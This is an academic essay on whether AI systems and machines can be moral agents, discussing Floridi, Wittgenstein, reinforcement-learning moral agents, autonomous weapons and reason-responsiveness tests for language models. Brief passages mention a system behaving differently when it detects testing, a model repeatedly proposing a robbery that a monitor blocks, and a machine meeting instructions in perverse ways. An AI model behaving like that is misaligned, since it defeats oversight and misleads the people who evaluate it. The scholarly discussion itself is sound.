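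Lu's standard is stricter than premise 3. Most people learn from their parents that stealing is wrong and never derive the principle for themselves, yet they can reason about it and feel that they have broken it. Lu also says that a system could meet all three conditions without being a moral agent, for instance if moral agency requires a sense of freedom that no machine has. So Lu supports the idea that moral behaviour may not be an agent's own, but doesn't offer a test of who is good or evil.

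The AlphaGo comparison also weakens another of Lu's claims. Lu argues that current language models don't reason morally because they produce moral judgements by predicting the next word and can't derive principles of their own. But Lu credits AlphaGo with insight even though it simply picks the move that most increases its chance of winning. If a program can have insight into Go while working like that, predicting words doesn't by itself rule out reasoning. We would have to examine what a language model can do to tell whether it reasons.

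### The choice of level

In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf object to the way Floridi uses levels of abstraction. They compare the user's view of a program with the designer's, and ask whether a program controlled by a table can modify that table. If it can't, they argue, the designer's view shows that it differs from a human being and is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. If it can modify the whole table, they hold that the designer still has strong moral responsibility, even if the program meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency.

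The claim about the fully modifiable program doesn't count against Floridi, who agrees that designers remain responsible. He gives the example of parents whose son, now in his thirties, turns out to be a serial killer. People may blame the parents bitterly, but the son is still a moral agent, however badly they brought him up. The claim by Grodzinsky and her colleagues about the program with a fixed table is more damaging, because its users may be unable to tell that the table is fixed.

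Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, object to the change of level itself. As Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri report their argument, morality already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and criteria, so Floridi begs the question if he enlarges the class of moral agents just by moving to a different level. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri add that a new description doesn't change the thing described. For example, describing a self-driving car as a system that makes decisions doesn't give it a mind.

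Floridi replies that the right level depends on the purpose. This is a fair answer to the charge that anything goes, and it also shows how his critics could argue against him without begging the question themselves. They can ask what we are trying to find out, rather than insist that morality has one fixed level. A level that includes only doses and deaths may be enough to decide which device to unplug, but it leaves out what we need to know to judge whether the nurse is evil.

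### Whether the critics assume their conclusion

Floridi suspects that his opponents simply assume artificial agents can't be moral agents. In the preface to his book, he complains that ethics treats deep-seated intuitions as the final test of moral ideas and relies on "very foggy ideas", such as intentionality. In other subjects, he says, we follow the argument even when it clashes with our intuitions, as when we accept that whales are not fish.

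The whale example gives his argument little support. Biologists had reasons for saying that whales were not fish. Whales breathe air and suckle their young, and biologists could explain why such features matter more to classification than living in the sea. Those who object to mindless morality similarly name two capacities and give a reason for thinking that they matter.

None of the objection's premises refers to machines or human beings. A Martian could have both capacities, reasoning about norms and judging her own conduct, and some human beings don't. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri point out that the standard account of moral agency already excludes babies, young children and people in the later stages of Alzheimer's disease. The account may be wrong, but it doesn't limit moral agency to humans or extend it to all of them.

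Floridi could make a better case by asking what the critics mean by "follow". A thermostat follows its settings in the sense that its behaviour matches them. If the critics mean this, premise 3 is false, because a thing can match a setting without reasoning. If they mean recognising a norm and acting on it, premise 3 is hard to deny. But premise 2 then means that we can properly call an agent good or evil only if it can recognise norms, a much stronger claim that Floridi rejects.

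So the critics have to defend premise 2 separately. Their best evidence is that people withdraw such judgements when they learn more about the agent. The woman in the lift stops thinking the man rude when she learns that he is deaf. If the murderous nurse turned out to have been sleepwalking, we would stop calling her evil, even though her patient still died. These reactions are evidence of what people mean by "evil" when they apply it to someone, though Floridi may dismiss them as more intuitions. If he uses the word without that implication, he is proposing a new meaning for it.

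### What it costs to deny a premise

Premise 4 is the least useful premise for a defender of mindless morality to deny. The defender would have to claim that anything that meets Floridi and Sanders's criteria already reasons and judges itself. That would mean MENACE judges its own play whenever the operator removes a bead after a loss.

Premise 3 is more open to attack, since good people often act without reasoning. A nurse who sees a patient slip will catch him before she has time to think. But the premise requires only that she be able to reason, and she can explain afterwards why she caught him. The objection would also still hold if only one of the two capacities were necessary, because the pump has neither. A defender could also claim that an agent can follow a norm without being able to reason about it, but he would then have to explain how following a norm differs from merely matching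 one, as a marble does when it rolls down a groove cut for it.

Floridi comes closest to denying premise 1. He argues in his book that only processes, such as actions, can be evil in themselves. An agent that starts an evil process deserves disrespect only for being its source, and a world in which nothing ever changed would contain no evil. On this view, calling the pump evil means only that it is a source of bad events.

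*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* says the "cost" of the theory is that it counts artificial agents as moral agents. Denying premise 1 has a bigger drawback. If "evil" means only that an agent is a source of bad events, people will need another word to distinguish the murderous nurse from the one who trusted the label, and they will probably use that word as they now use "evil".

Such a thin notion of a moral agent is also hard to use consistently. Floridi himself writes that moral agents have a duty to look after their environment, and that their capacity to promote good and oppose evil gives them the highest moral value. If he counts the pump among these agents, it has a duty and a moral value that few people would grant it. If he means only human beings and others like them, he is using "moral agent" in something like the standard sense.

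A defender might do better to accept that "evil" appraises the agent but deny premise 2. We call a slow clock bad without supposing that it could have tried harder. Perhaps we can judge the pump in the same way, by a standard that the hospital understands but the pump doesn't. But a bad clock is not an immoral one. Nobody thinks a rotten step is wicked, even when lives depend on the staircase, so the fact that lives depend on the pump isn't enough to make its standard a moral one.

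## Normativity: where the standard of good and evil comes from

If an infusion pump that gives an overdose is evil and a rotten step isn't, the pump must break a moral standard and not only a technical one. Criterion (O) doesn't specify which standards are moral. It counts an agent as a moral agent if the agent can cause moral good or evil, so we can't apply it until we know which effects are morally good or evil and which are merely convenient or annoying.

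### Is the criterion circular?

Criterion (O) would be circular if moral evil were defined as the evil that moral agents do. Similarly, if a dictionary defined a poisoner as someone who gives people poison, and poison as whatever poisoners give people, a reader who didn't already know what poison is would learn nothing. The traditional division of evils comes close to this circularity, since it traces moral evil to what people intend or negligently let happen.

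The fault disappears if we can explain good and evil without mentioning moral agents, as a toxicologist can explain poison by its effect on the liver. But that explanation has to come from outside (O). A contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) remarks that Floridi and Sanders's definition applies "regardless of who actually decides" what is good or evil. An engineer may welcome this, because she can build to whatever standard her client chooses. But if the client runs a gang and thinks it good to silence witnesses, a program that reliably silences them is good by his standard. Most of us would say his standard is wrong, but we can't use (O) to show it.

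### Metaphysical entropy

Floridi's own explanation is that evil is an increase in "metaphysical entropy", by which he means the destruction or corruption of informational entities. He counts everything that exists as an informational entity, including paintings, stars and stones as well as people, and calls the whole collection the infosphere. Destruction ends an entity altogether, as when a fire burns down a library. Corruption spoils or removes some of an entity's properties and leaves a poorer thing in its place, as when a vandal tears the maps out of an atlas. The idea descends from an old doctrine that evil is only an absence of good.

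Physicists and engineers don't mean by entropy what Floridi means. In physics it measures a system's disorder, which rises when an ice cube melts in a glass of water. In the mathematical theory of communication it measures how uncertain someone is before a message arrives. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits. Letting ice melt and swapping a biased coin for a fair one both raise entropy, but neither is wrong. Floridi admits that his choice of word was "very unfortunate" and has misled many readers.

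Floridi builds four principles on this idea: we ought not to cause metaphysical entropy, and we ought to prevent it, remove it, and help entities and the infosphere flourish. An action is unconditionally good only if it causes no entropy and satisfies at least one of the other principles. Few good actions meet this standard. A surgeon who removes a tumour destroys some tissue but leaves the world better overall, and Floridi accepts that kind of trade-off.

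This breaks the simple circle, because we can see that a fire has destroyed a library without asking whether the fire was a moral agent. Theft is a harder case. Floridi counts stealing among the obvious ways of impoverishing the infosphere. But suppose a thief takes a painting from its owner's damp flat, hangs it in a dry room and looks after it well, so that the painting is better off. Floridi could reply that the theft has damaged the owner's relation to his painting, but a sale ends that relation too. To explain why the theft impoverishes the world and the sale doesn't, we have to say that the thief had no right to the painting, and then we are using a moral standard to decide what counts as entropy. Floridi comes close to accepting this. He leaves it to other theories to describe what is essential to each kind of entity, and for human beings he refers us to the analysis of human rights.

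### From "is" to "ought"

Critics also accuse Floridi of the naturalistic fallacy, by which they mean deriving what ought to be from what is. For example, "the fire destroyed the library" does not by itself imply that anyone ought to have put the fire out. Floridi accepts this general point, which David Hume made in the eighteenth century, but replies that it counts against his view only if reality has no value in itself. He follows Plato and Spinoza in holding that to exist is already to be good, so values can be found in the world.

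The reply is logically valid. If existence is good, and we ought not to destroy what is good without a better reason, then we ought to put out the fire. But the conclusion depends on an added premise about value, and the critic can ask why she should believe it. Floridi concedes that one may need "a spiritualistic form of naturalism" to find his approach attractive.

Floridi also tries to shift the burden of proof. He would have us treat each thing in the universe as worthy of respect until someone shows that it isn't, rather than ask why we should care about it. We would need good reasons to start hating something, he says, but not to start loving it. But respecting one thing can conflict with respecting another. A conservator who cleans a painting destroys the dirt on it, and on Floridi's view she owes the dirt some respect, though less than she owes the painting. It is hard to see what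 this respect amounts to unless it could change what she does, and if it could, she is entitled to a reason for giving it.

### Lint and toxic waste

A related objection is that the theory implies that value, and therefore evil, exists almost everywhere. Critics say it makes a human being no more valuable than a vat of toxic waste and gives us a duty to help pieces of lint flourish. Floridi answers that everything has some minimal value, which other claims can override, but that some things have more value than others, just as all physical objects take up space but differ in size. On his account, an entity's value rises with its contribution to the well-being of the infosphere, so we may, and sometimes must, destroy a virus.

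That deals with the toxic waste case, but the lint case is still a problem for criterion (O), which depends on whether an agent can cause evil and not on how much. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner learns the layout of a flat and adjusts its route, so that it meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for an agent. If lint has even a little value, the vacuum cleaner does a little evil by shredding it, and that is enough to make it a moral agent under (O).

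Floridi grants that, strictly speaking, hardly any process leaves the level of metaphysical entropy unchanged, but he still thinks we are right to treat most of what happens as neither good nor evil. He says we tolerate small changes, which hardly count next to killing and torture. The world also absorbs a good deal of damage, as when careful drivers save a reckless one from an accident. This is sensible, and it would let him exclude the lint. But people have to judge which damage is serious enough to matter morally, because neither (O) nor the definition of metaphysical entropy specifies this.

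### Who sets the threshold?

People also have to set the limit that separates good agents from evil ones. Floridi thinks that for artificial agents we can in principle express this morality threshold as a formula. But when critics ask how he measures moral value, he writes that judgements about moral thresholds call for practical wisdom and "cannot be seriously quantified". Both statements can be true if people make the moral judgement first and then write it down as a number. For the infusion pump, a hospital's pharmacists might weigh pain relief against the risk to breathing, agree on 5 mg a dose, and have a technician enter the figure.

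If the people who set the limit decide next month that 10 mg is safe, a 9 mg dose will no longer break it. Under the 2004 wording, a pump that gives 9 mg the day before the change is evil and an identical pump that gives the same dose the day after is good, so nothing about the pumps explains the difference.

Some critics go further and say that whether anything a machine does counts as a moral action depends on human convention. Floridi calls this a dangerous form of relativism. He gives the example of a computerised anti-aircraft gun that went out of control during an exercise in South Africa in 2007 and killed nine soldiers. The official verdict was mechanical fault and human negligence, and he doubts that we can interpret such a case however we like. He is right that no convention could make those deaths harmless. But a standard can be true without being the machine's own. An abacus can't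 hold itself to the truth that seven and five make twelve, and the gun can't hold itself to the truth that those soldiers should not have died, even if that truth is just as certain.

Floridi's own theory of obligation derives the standard from a hypothetical pact among human agents, which he calls the ontic trust. He models it on the trusts of English law, in which one person manages property for the benefit of others. In the ontic trust, the property is the world. Past and present generations hand it on, those now alive look after it, and the beneficiaries include everything that exists now or will exist later. He says that all human agents enter this pact by coming into existence. A pump can damage what the trust protects, but as he describes the trust, it is not one of the trustees.

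The pump's limit is an external norm, but not just because somebody else set it. The pharmacists set the nurse's limit too, and she may still treat it as binding.

### Accordance with a rule and following it

Philosophers take from Ludwig Wittgenstein a distinction between acting in accordance with a rule and following it, which helps explain how the nurse differs from the pump. An agent acts in accordance with a rule when what it does matches the rule. It follows the rule when it lets the rule guide what it does and counts a departure as a mistake. A toddler who pushes a bishop diagonally across a chessboard acts in accordance with the rules of chess. A beginner who moves it diagonally because that is how bishops move is following the rules, and she will take the move back if her hand slips.

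A record of correct behaviour can't show which rule a thing is following, or whether it is following one at all. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who is told to keep adding 2. The pupil writes the even numbers correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, sure that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both the teacher's rule and his own. The pump's first 9,999 doses fit the rule "never give more than 5 mg", but they also fit "never give more than 5 mg while the sensor works".

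Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply a related point of Wittgenstein's to machines. They argue that no rule contains the criteria for its own application, so a clever machine may satisfy our instructions in a way we never wanted. If told to make people happy, it might paralyse their faces into smiles. Athletes can also follow rules in unwanted ways. In the 1890s, American football players linked arms in a V in front of the man with the ball and charged down the pitch. No rule forbade this "flying wedge", but it was dangerous and dull, and it was soon banned. The people who changed the rules appealed to values such as skill and flair, which the rulebook didn't mention. Badea and Artus conclude that the values which guide us in applying a rule lie outside the rule. A player can still hold such values, and may care about the game more than the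 rulebook requires.

Suppose that the pump gives two doses of 5 mg a minute apart. Neither dose exceeds the limit, but together they may stop the patient breathing. A nurse who knew what the limit was for wouldn't give the second dose. If she gave it through inattention, she would see that she had made a mistake, even though neither dose broke the rule. An internalised norm would let the pump apply the limit according to its purpose and recognise its own failures. Such a norm could still be public. Wittgenstein insisted that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. A nurse who sincerely believes that 50 mg is within the limit is still wrong, and other people can correct her by the standard she holds herself to.

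### Moral goals as rewards

Many engineers now try to make machines behave morally through reinforcement learning. A program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually learns a policy (a way of choosing actions in each situation) that earns as much reward as possible in the long run. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, adopt Floridi and Sanders's definition of a moral agent and note that such programs are well placed to meet it. They regard the definition as stipulative, meaning that it sets out how to use the term and is not a finding about what moral agents are.

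According to Knoks and Slavkovik, much of this engineering is based on the simple idea that moral good and evil are just further goals that users specify, so engineers can write them into the reward. They think this idea is sensible but very general. They add that we should call a program's behaviour moral only if the program has a separate reward function for morality, so that there is a definite moral standard to judge it by.

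One of the systems Knoks and Slavkovik criticise plays the video game Pac-Man. Noothigattu and colleagues trained one policy to score points and another to imitate players who left the ghosts uneaten, and a third component chooses between the two policies at each moment. The researchers can adjust one setting to make Pac-Man spare the ghosts or score more points. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the rewards behind the second policy mix points with moral penalties, so there is no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral. One might add that the researchers decide how much the ghosts matter, and that Pac-Man doesn't treat eating them as wrong at any setting.

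Abel, MacGlashan and Littman do give their program a separate moral reward. The program isn't told whether the ethical act is to bake people a cake or to kill them. It can do either at once, or first ask a companion which is right. Baking earns 1 point if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. Suppose each possibility is equally likely, a wrong choice earns nothing and asking loses no points. Then baking at once earns 0.5 points on average, killing at once earns 1.5, and asking first earns 2. The program learns to ask, but it will kill if the companion says that killing is right, and killing without asking is its second-best option. Knoks and Slavkovik remark that the policy is moral only incidentally, because the program chose it for its expected reward.

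Knoks and Slavkovik's own condition doesn't fully solve this problem. They hold that the moral reward function works in the same way as one that represents the program's self-interest. If an engineer swapped the labels on the two functions without changing the numbers, people would read the program differently, but it would behave exactly as before. To meet this objection, someone would have to show that the program can do more with a moral norm than collect the reward attached to it. For instance, it would have to recognise that an action that earned full reward was still wrong because the engineers had described the goal badly. Knoks and Slavkovik don't claim that any current program can do this. They want criteria for classifying behaviour, and a program could meet those criteria by acting in accordance with moral norms without following them.

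### Artificial persons

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, start from the political philosopher John Rawls, for whom a person, in questions of political justice, is anyone with a sense of justice and a conception of the good. Someone with a sense of justice understands principles of justice, can apply them, and acts from them "and not merely in accordance with" them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a machine without feelings could in principle have both capacities. They read the sense of justice broadly, as a general ability to form judgements and constrain one's actions in light of many kinds of moral norm.

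On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's reading of Rawls, we can judge whether a machine acts from a principle without observing its motives directly. Rawls wanted to distinguish citizens who are committed to principles from those who obey them only while it suits them, and the two differ in what they would do if circumstances changed. So a machine acts from a principle if it would keep to it across a wide range of circumstances, including those in which breaking it would serve its interests. Researchers could place the same system in the majority in some simulations and in a minority in others, and see whether its view of what is fair changes with its position. They can also intervene in a model's internal workings to test whether a principle contributes to its decisions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar acknowledge that a sophisticated system might notice that it was being tested and behave differently.

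Reliably keeping to a limit can't be enough to count as following it. A pump with a steel stop that prevents more than 5 mg from leaving the syringe will keep to the limit in every circumstance, but it doesn't follow the limit. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can reply that they require an agent to understand the limit and apply it to cases, and the pump does neither. A person of firm character may be just as unable to give a fatal overdose, but that is because she understands why she mustn't.

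They are less careful about the means. The mechanisms they say might take the place of human commitment include a software monitor that blocks any forbidden action a system proposes. Suppose that every morning a language model proposes to rob a bank and the monitor stops it. The model's clean record is no more evidence of goodness than that of a would-be robber whom a policeman always stops. One could answer that the agent is the model and monitor together, just as a person's conscience is part of the person. That may be right if the monitor itself can tell robbery from a lawful withdrawal and knows why the difference matters. If it only matches forbidden phrases, it is a mechanical restraint like the steel stop.

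Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't think that present systems fully have either capacity, or that future ones will acquire them unless someone designs them to. But they argue that language models are already considerably competent with norms. The models can explain the main moral theories well enough to pass a graduate examination, pick out what matters morally in an unfamiliar case, and give judgements that vary less with the wording of the question than most people's do. This is more than the pump can do, and more than criterion (O) requires. It partly answers the objection, because a system that can explain why two small doses are as dangerous as one large one is doing more than matching a number.

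Someone can judge cases well without holding herself to the norm, as when a lawyer who can explain the tax code perfectly cheats on her own return. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can make normative judgements about its options and has the control needed to choose between them. Dai allows that an AI system may represent complex moral judgements, but points out that this doesn't mean it can act on them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar would therefore have to show that a system's good judgement about cases governs what it does as well as what it writes about other people's dilemmas.

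They would also have to show that the system doesn't adopt just any norms it is given. Developers already guide language models with long documents that describe the values and character a model should have. If a hospital gave its nurses a new handbook that permitted fatal overdoses whenever beds ran short, a good nurse would refuse to follow it. If a language model that ran the hospital's drug pumps accepted the new handbook as readily as the old one, its norms would still be external. Retraining the model on the new handbook would be a weaker test, since years of indoctrination might change the nurse as well.

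## Reasoning: doing the right thing and doing it for a reason

In the usual retelling, Kant's prudent merchant is a shopkeeper who gives a child the right change because honesty is good for business. He can reason, as premise 3 of the objection requires. He weighs the pennies he could take from the child against the trade he would lose if her parents found out, and acts accordingly. So the ability to reason doesn't make an agent good or evil, though the nurse who murders her patient may plan the murder carefully. But if an agent can reason, we can ask which reasons it acted on. That question seems to have no answer for the infusion pump. It gives the right dose, but not because the patient needs it or because an overdose would be bad for business.

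We can still explain why the pump does what it does. Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, distinguishes the reasons why someone acts from the reasons for which they act. If a student misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping explains their absence, but it wasn't their reason for staying away. A robot's programming and surroundings similarly explain its behaviour. The dispute is about whether a machine could also have reasons for which it acts.

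People use the word "reasoning" for at least three things. The first is explicit deliberation, in which an agent spells out considerations and draws a conclusion from them. The second is responsiveness to reasons, which an agent has when the considerations for and against an action affect what it does, whether or not it spells them out. A nurse who catches a falling patient before she has time to think is responsive to reasons. The third is moral understanding, which an agent has when it grasps why those considerations matter. A new clerk who gives each consideration the weight prescribed by the office manual may not understand why it matters.

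### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is a white boy travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. The adults at home have taught Huck that Jim belongs to Miss Watson, so he believes that helping Jim escape is stealing from a woman who never harmed Huck. He thinks this through, decides to report Jim, and sets off in a canoe to do it. When two armed men ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he finds that he can't give Jim away. He says the man is white, and afterwards he despises himself for being too weak to do what he thinks is right.

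The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the episode famous as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. On his reading, all of Huck's arguments favor turning Jim in, and he has only a feeling against it. Nomy Arpaly gives Huck more credit. On her reading, Huck protects Jim because their time together has shown him that Jim is a person like himself, although he could never turn this into an argument.

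In a passage that Véliz quotes, Arpaly holds that someone deserves praise for doing the right thing if she acts for the reasons that make it right. The shopkeeper fails this test. Huck passes if Jim's humanity moves him, but he would fail if he had lied only because he needed help with the raft.

So a good action needn't result from explicit deliberation. In Huck's case, deliberation would have led to a worse one. But the example doesn't refute premise 3, which requires only that an agent be able to reason, and Huck reasons at length, if badly. To refute it, someone would need an agent that responded to Jim as Huck does but couldn't reason at all. (Some philosophers think that certain animals are moved by moral considerations in roughly this way.)

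A display of deliberation doesn't show that an agent is responding to the reasons it lists. Suppose a manager decides to sack a man he dislikes, then writes a page of pros and cons for the file. The page reads like reasoning, but it didn't influence the decision. Similarly, when a machine prints an argument for what it does, that argument may not have influenced its action.

### Soldiers who kill for the wrong reasons

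In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) discuss weapons that would choose and attack targets without human control. Many objections to such weapons concern faults that engineers may one day correct, such as poor target recognition. Purves and his co-authors wanted objections that would still apply to a much better weapon.

One of their arguments, as the blog post *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) reconstructs it, is that no machine can exercise moral judgement, because a machine could do so only if people could reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles, and they can't. The main support comes from philosophers such as John McDowell, who thought that however carefully someone wrote a moral code, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases.

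Their other argument applies even if the weapon makes no mistakes. Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who hates the enemy's race and is delighted to have a chance to kill its members, but who kills only those whom the laws of war allow him to kill. They think something is still morally wrong with what he does. They also imagine a sociopath who shoots only legitimate targets but can't be moved by moral reasons. An army may recruit a few such men by accident, but most of us would be appalled if it recruited them as a matter of policy. In their view, an army of autonomous weapons would be like an army of sociopaths. To act for a reason, an agent must at least regard something as counting in favour of the action, or find that a consideration stands out when deciding what to do. They believe that machines can do neither.

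The two soldiers support different conclusions. The racist acts for a bad reason, hatred, which a weapon doesn't have. The sociopath is more like a weapon, but his case shows mainly that an agent deserves no moral credit for choosing the right target if moral reasons had no part in the choice. Critics of mindless morality can use that conclusion, because it means two agents with the same record may deserve different appraisals.

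This objection is less persuasive as a reason to keep the weapons out of war. *Should we stop killer robots?* compares a soldier of sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time with a weapon that has no moral judgement but picks the wrong target only 5 per cent of the time. Using the weapon would mean 15 fewer wrongful attacks for every 100 targets. Young (2022), in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?*, also points out that human soldiers don't always act ideally. Purves and colleagues accept that a weapon's benefits could outweigh their objection. They consider a landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. Their argument counts against this mine but not against an ordinary one, because only the first chooses whom to kill. Yet they agree that its ability to spare civilians would be a moral improvement. If the mine spared a child, it would be odd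 to complain to her parents that it had no reason for doing so.

### Building responsiveness to reasons

The claim that machines can't respond to reasons needs its own defence. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that Purves and colleagues rely on an outdated picture of AI, in which programmers write every rule a machine follows. A program that learns chess by trial and error becomes sensitive to considerations such as material advantage and the king's safety, which then guide its moves. The essay also describes Noah Goodall's proposal to train a network for self-driving cars on recordings and simulations of crashes and near misses, with people scoring the possible outcomes as morally better or worse.

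This answers the argument about rules, since nobody has to write the moral code in advance. It doesn't yet show that the program would respond to moral reasons. The king's safety is a reason to move a pawn only for a player who is trying to win. The shopkeeper likewise cares what the child's parents think because their opinion affects his profits.

Semler describes responsiveness to moral reasons more exactly. Suppose Aleks can take a short way home that would injure a bystander or a longer way that would injure nobody. To respond to moral reasons, he must notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as counting against the short way, and base his choice on it, so that he would choose differently if the relevant facts were different. A person may have one of these abilities without another. For example, someone may know that causing pain is a reason against doing something but be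 bad at reading pain in people's faces.

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) describes a program designed partly with these demands in mind. The program operates in a simple simulated world with two shores and a narrow bridge, and its task is to deliver a package across the river as fast as possible. People wander about and sometimes fall in. If the program moves onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a while unless the program pulls them out.

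The program learns to deliver packages by reinforcement learning, but a separate module restricts what it may do. The module contains default rules, which link a morally relevant fact to an obligation and hold unless something overrides them. Let *B* mean that someone is on the bridge and *D* that someone is drowning. The example uses two rules and a ranking:

- δ₁: *B* → wait
- δ₂: *D* → rescue
- δ₁ < δ₂, which means that δ₂ has priority

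The logic comes from the philosopher John Horty. A fact triggers a rule, and the triggered rule is binding unless it conflicts with other rules the agent accepts or a higher-ranking rule defeats it. If someone is on the bridge and nobody is drowning, the program must wait. If someone is drowning and the bridge is clear, it must go to the rescue. If both facts hold and it can fulfil both obligations, both are binding. But if the person on the bridge is blocking the way to the person in the water, it can't do both, so the rescue rule defeats the waiting rule and the program must attempt the rescue. The module then rules out any move that doesn't meet the program's obligations.

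A "moral judge", who may be a person or another program, teaches it these rules. Suppose it ignores a drowning man because it has no rule about drowning. The judge tells it that it should have rescued him because he was in the water, and the program then adds δ₂. The judge thus tells the program which fact should have made a difference, whereas the operator who corrects MENACE at noughts and crosses only takes away a bead.

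Baum and colleagues left testing their design to later work. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, built a first prototype, with a rule-based program as the judge. In initial tests in simulated bridge worlds, the prototype learned rules from the judge's feedback and followed the obligations it derived from them. It also had limitations, some in the design and some in Dargasz's implementation.

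Such a program responds to reasons to some extent. Its behaviour depends on the right facts, since it will put off its delivery to save someone in the water and carry on if nobody is there. It can also let one consideration override another, which the pump can't do. But in the design by Baum and colleagues, the program is given labels for the morally relevant facts, so it never has to work out that a man waving his arms in the river is drowning.

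A harder problem arises when the program has to choose between duties. Dargasz replaces its duty to wait with a duty not to push people off the bridge. If the program ranks rescue above this duty, it may push one person into the river to reach another, and Dargasz says that it is then arguably reasoning soundly. A lifeguard would see that the man she pushed in would be drowning too, so he would need rescue just as urgently. She might still push him if she knew that he was a strong swimmer or that she could save them both. The program applies its ranking without grasping what the ranking is for. Engineers could add a rule about swimmers, then one about children, then one about swimmers with a newly broken arm, but McDowell expected that rules would keep needing such additions. Dargasz also discusses the framework's neglect of consequences and their probabilities.

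### How to tell which reason an agent acts on

We can change the shopkeeper's circumstances to test whether he, like some of Rawls's citizens, is honest only while it suits him. Suppose he is alone in the shop when a tourist who can't count the local coins comes in, ten minutes before her train leaves. If he gives her too little change, we have good evidence that he wasn't honest with the child for honesty's sake.

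*Doing the right thing for the right reason* (2023) applies a similar idea to programs trained by reinforcement learning. Its method is to increase what a program must give up to help another agent and see whether the program still helps. The same increase is then applied when nothing moral is at stake, and the two responses are compared. An agent that helps because helping is right should be harder to deter when somebody needs help than when it is pursuing a morally neutral goal.

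The programs appeared to go on helping however much they lost by it, but the researchers concluded nothing about their morality, because they had tested only the moral half of the comparison. The programs may just have been inflexible, and the researchers suspected that they would carry on even if the agent that needed help were removed. A man who keeps holding a door open after everyone has gone through isn't being polite. The study therefore provides a useful test but no example of a program that passes it. Even the full comparison would miss some good people, since a decent man might stop helping a neighbour with her shopping if he would otherwise lose his job.

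Language models seem to offer better evidence because they can write down reasons for their answers, but these reasons may be like the manager's page of pros and cons. Suppose a hospital asks a model which of two patients should get the last bed. The model picks Mrs Ames and gives as its reason that she is more seriously ill than Mr Bell. To test whether the model is responsive to reasons, researchers could ask again with the names in the opposite order, or ask who should go without the bed. If the model then gave the bed to Mr Bell, the wording would have affected a decision that should depend on the patients' needs.

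They would need a different test to find out whether the reason the model wrote down led to its answer. They could swap the two patients' medical conditions and change nothing else. If the model still chose Mrs Ames, but now explained that she was older, the severity of her illness probably hadn't decided its first choice. A model that fails this test might still respond to reasons other than the ones it gives, as Huck does.

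People would sometimes fail both tests. An interviewer may believe that he chose a candidate for her experience when he really chose her because he liked her accent. We wouldn't conclude from one such case that he can't respond to reasons, but we might if he did the same thing at every interview, even after his colleagues had pointed it out. It is fair to look for the same kind of pattern in a language model. But even a model that passed every time might not know why a sick person's need matters.

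### Understanding without feeling

According to Semler, someone who follows a moral rulebook may respond to moral reasons without understanding them. Semler uses a list of abilities from the philosopher Alison Hills to explain what understanding adds. Someone who understands why an action is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can also work out from the reasons that the action is wrong, and do the same in similar cases she hasn't met before. The lifeguard on the bridge has all these abilities, while the program, with its two rules and a ranking, falls well short of them.

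Véliz thinks an agent needs to feel something to understand morality. She asks us to imagine "moral zombies", which behave exactly like humans but have no experiences. A moral zombie gives to charity and sometimes betrays its friends, but it feels no joy when it saves a life and no guilt when it kills someone. Véliz holds that such a creature could do good and harm, as a hurricane can, but couldn't be a moral agent. She thinks existing algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of the tasks they perform.

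Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her groceries and offers to carry them. According to Véliz, the woman's difficulty is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason. The robot doesn't know how aching arms feel or care whether hers ache. Or suppose a moral zombie is standing on someone's foot and moves when she says that it hurts. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to her reason if it has never felt pain.

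Some of her other points apply only to simple programs. She says that an algorithm can only follow stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, an algorithm told not to make people cry may refuse to vaccinate a child. That is a good objection to such a program, but a moral zombie would vaccinate the child, since by definition it behaves as we do. She also says that we can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only reprogram it. This is less clear now that people can change a language model's answer by arguing with it. To decide whether that is persuasion, we would want to know whether good arguments move it more than bad ones.

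Semler replies that feeling is only one way of finding out what matters. No human knows what it is like to be an octopus in pain, but we can understand why it is wrong to hurt one. Having occasionally been sad is also not enough for someone to understand what a depressed friend is going through. She may learn far more by listening to him than by recalling her own bad days.

Véliz accepts that we can sympathise with a pain we haven't felt ourselves. A man can sympathise with a woman in labour because he knows what some pains are like. Semler asks why so little experience should matter so much. If I learn so little from a stubbed toe about depression or what an octopus feels, why couldn't I understand anything about suffering without it? Véliz could answer that the toe gives me one clear example of something bad, and that I extend the idea from there, while a zombie has to rely entirely on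 what others say. That seems a real difference, but most of us know about famine only from other people's reports, and we can still send food because people are starving.

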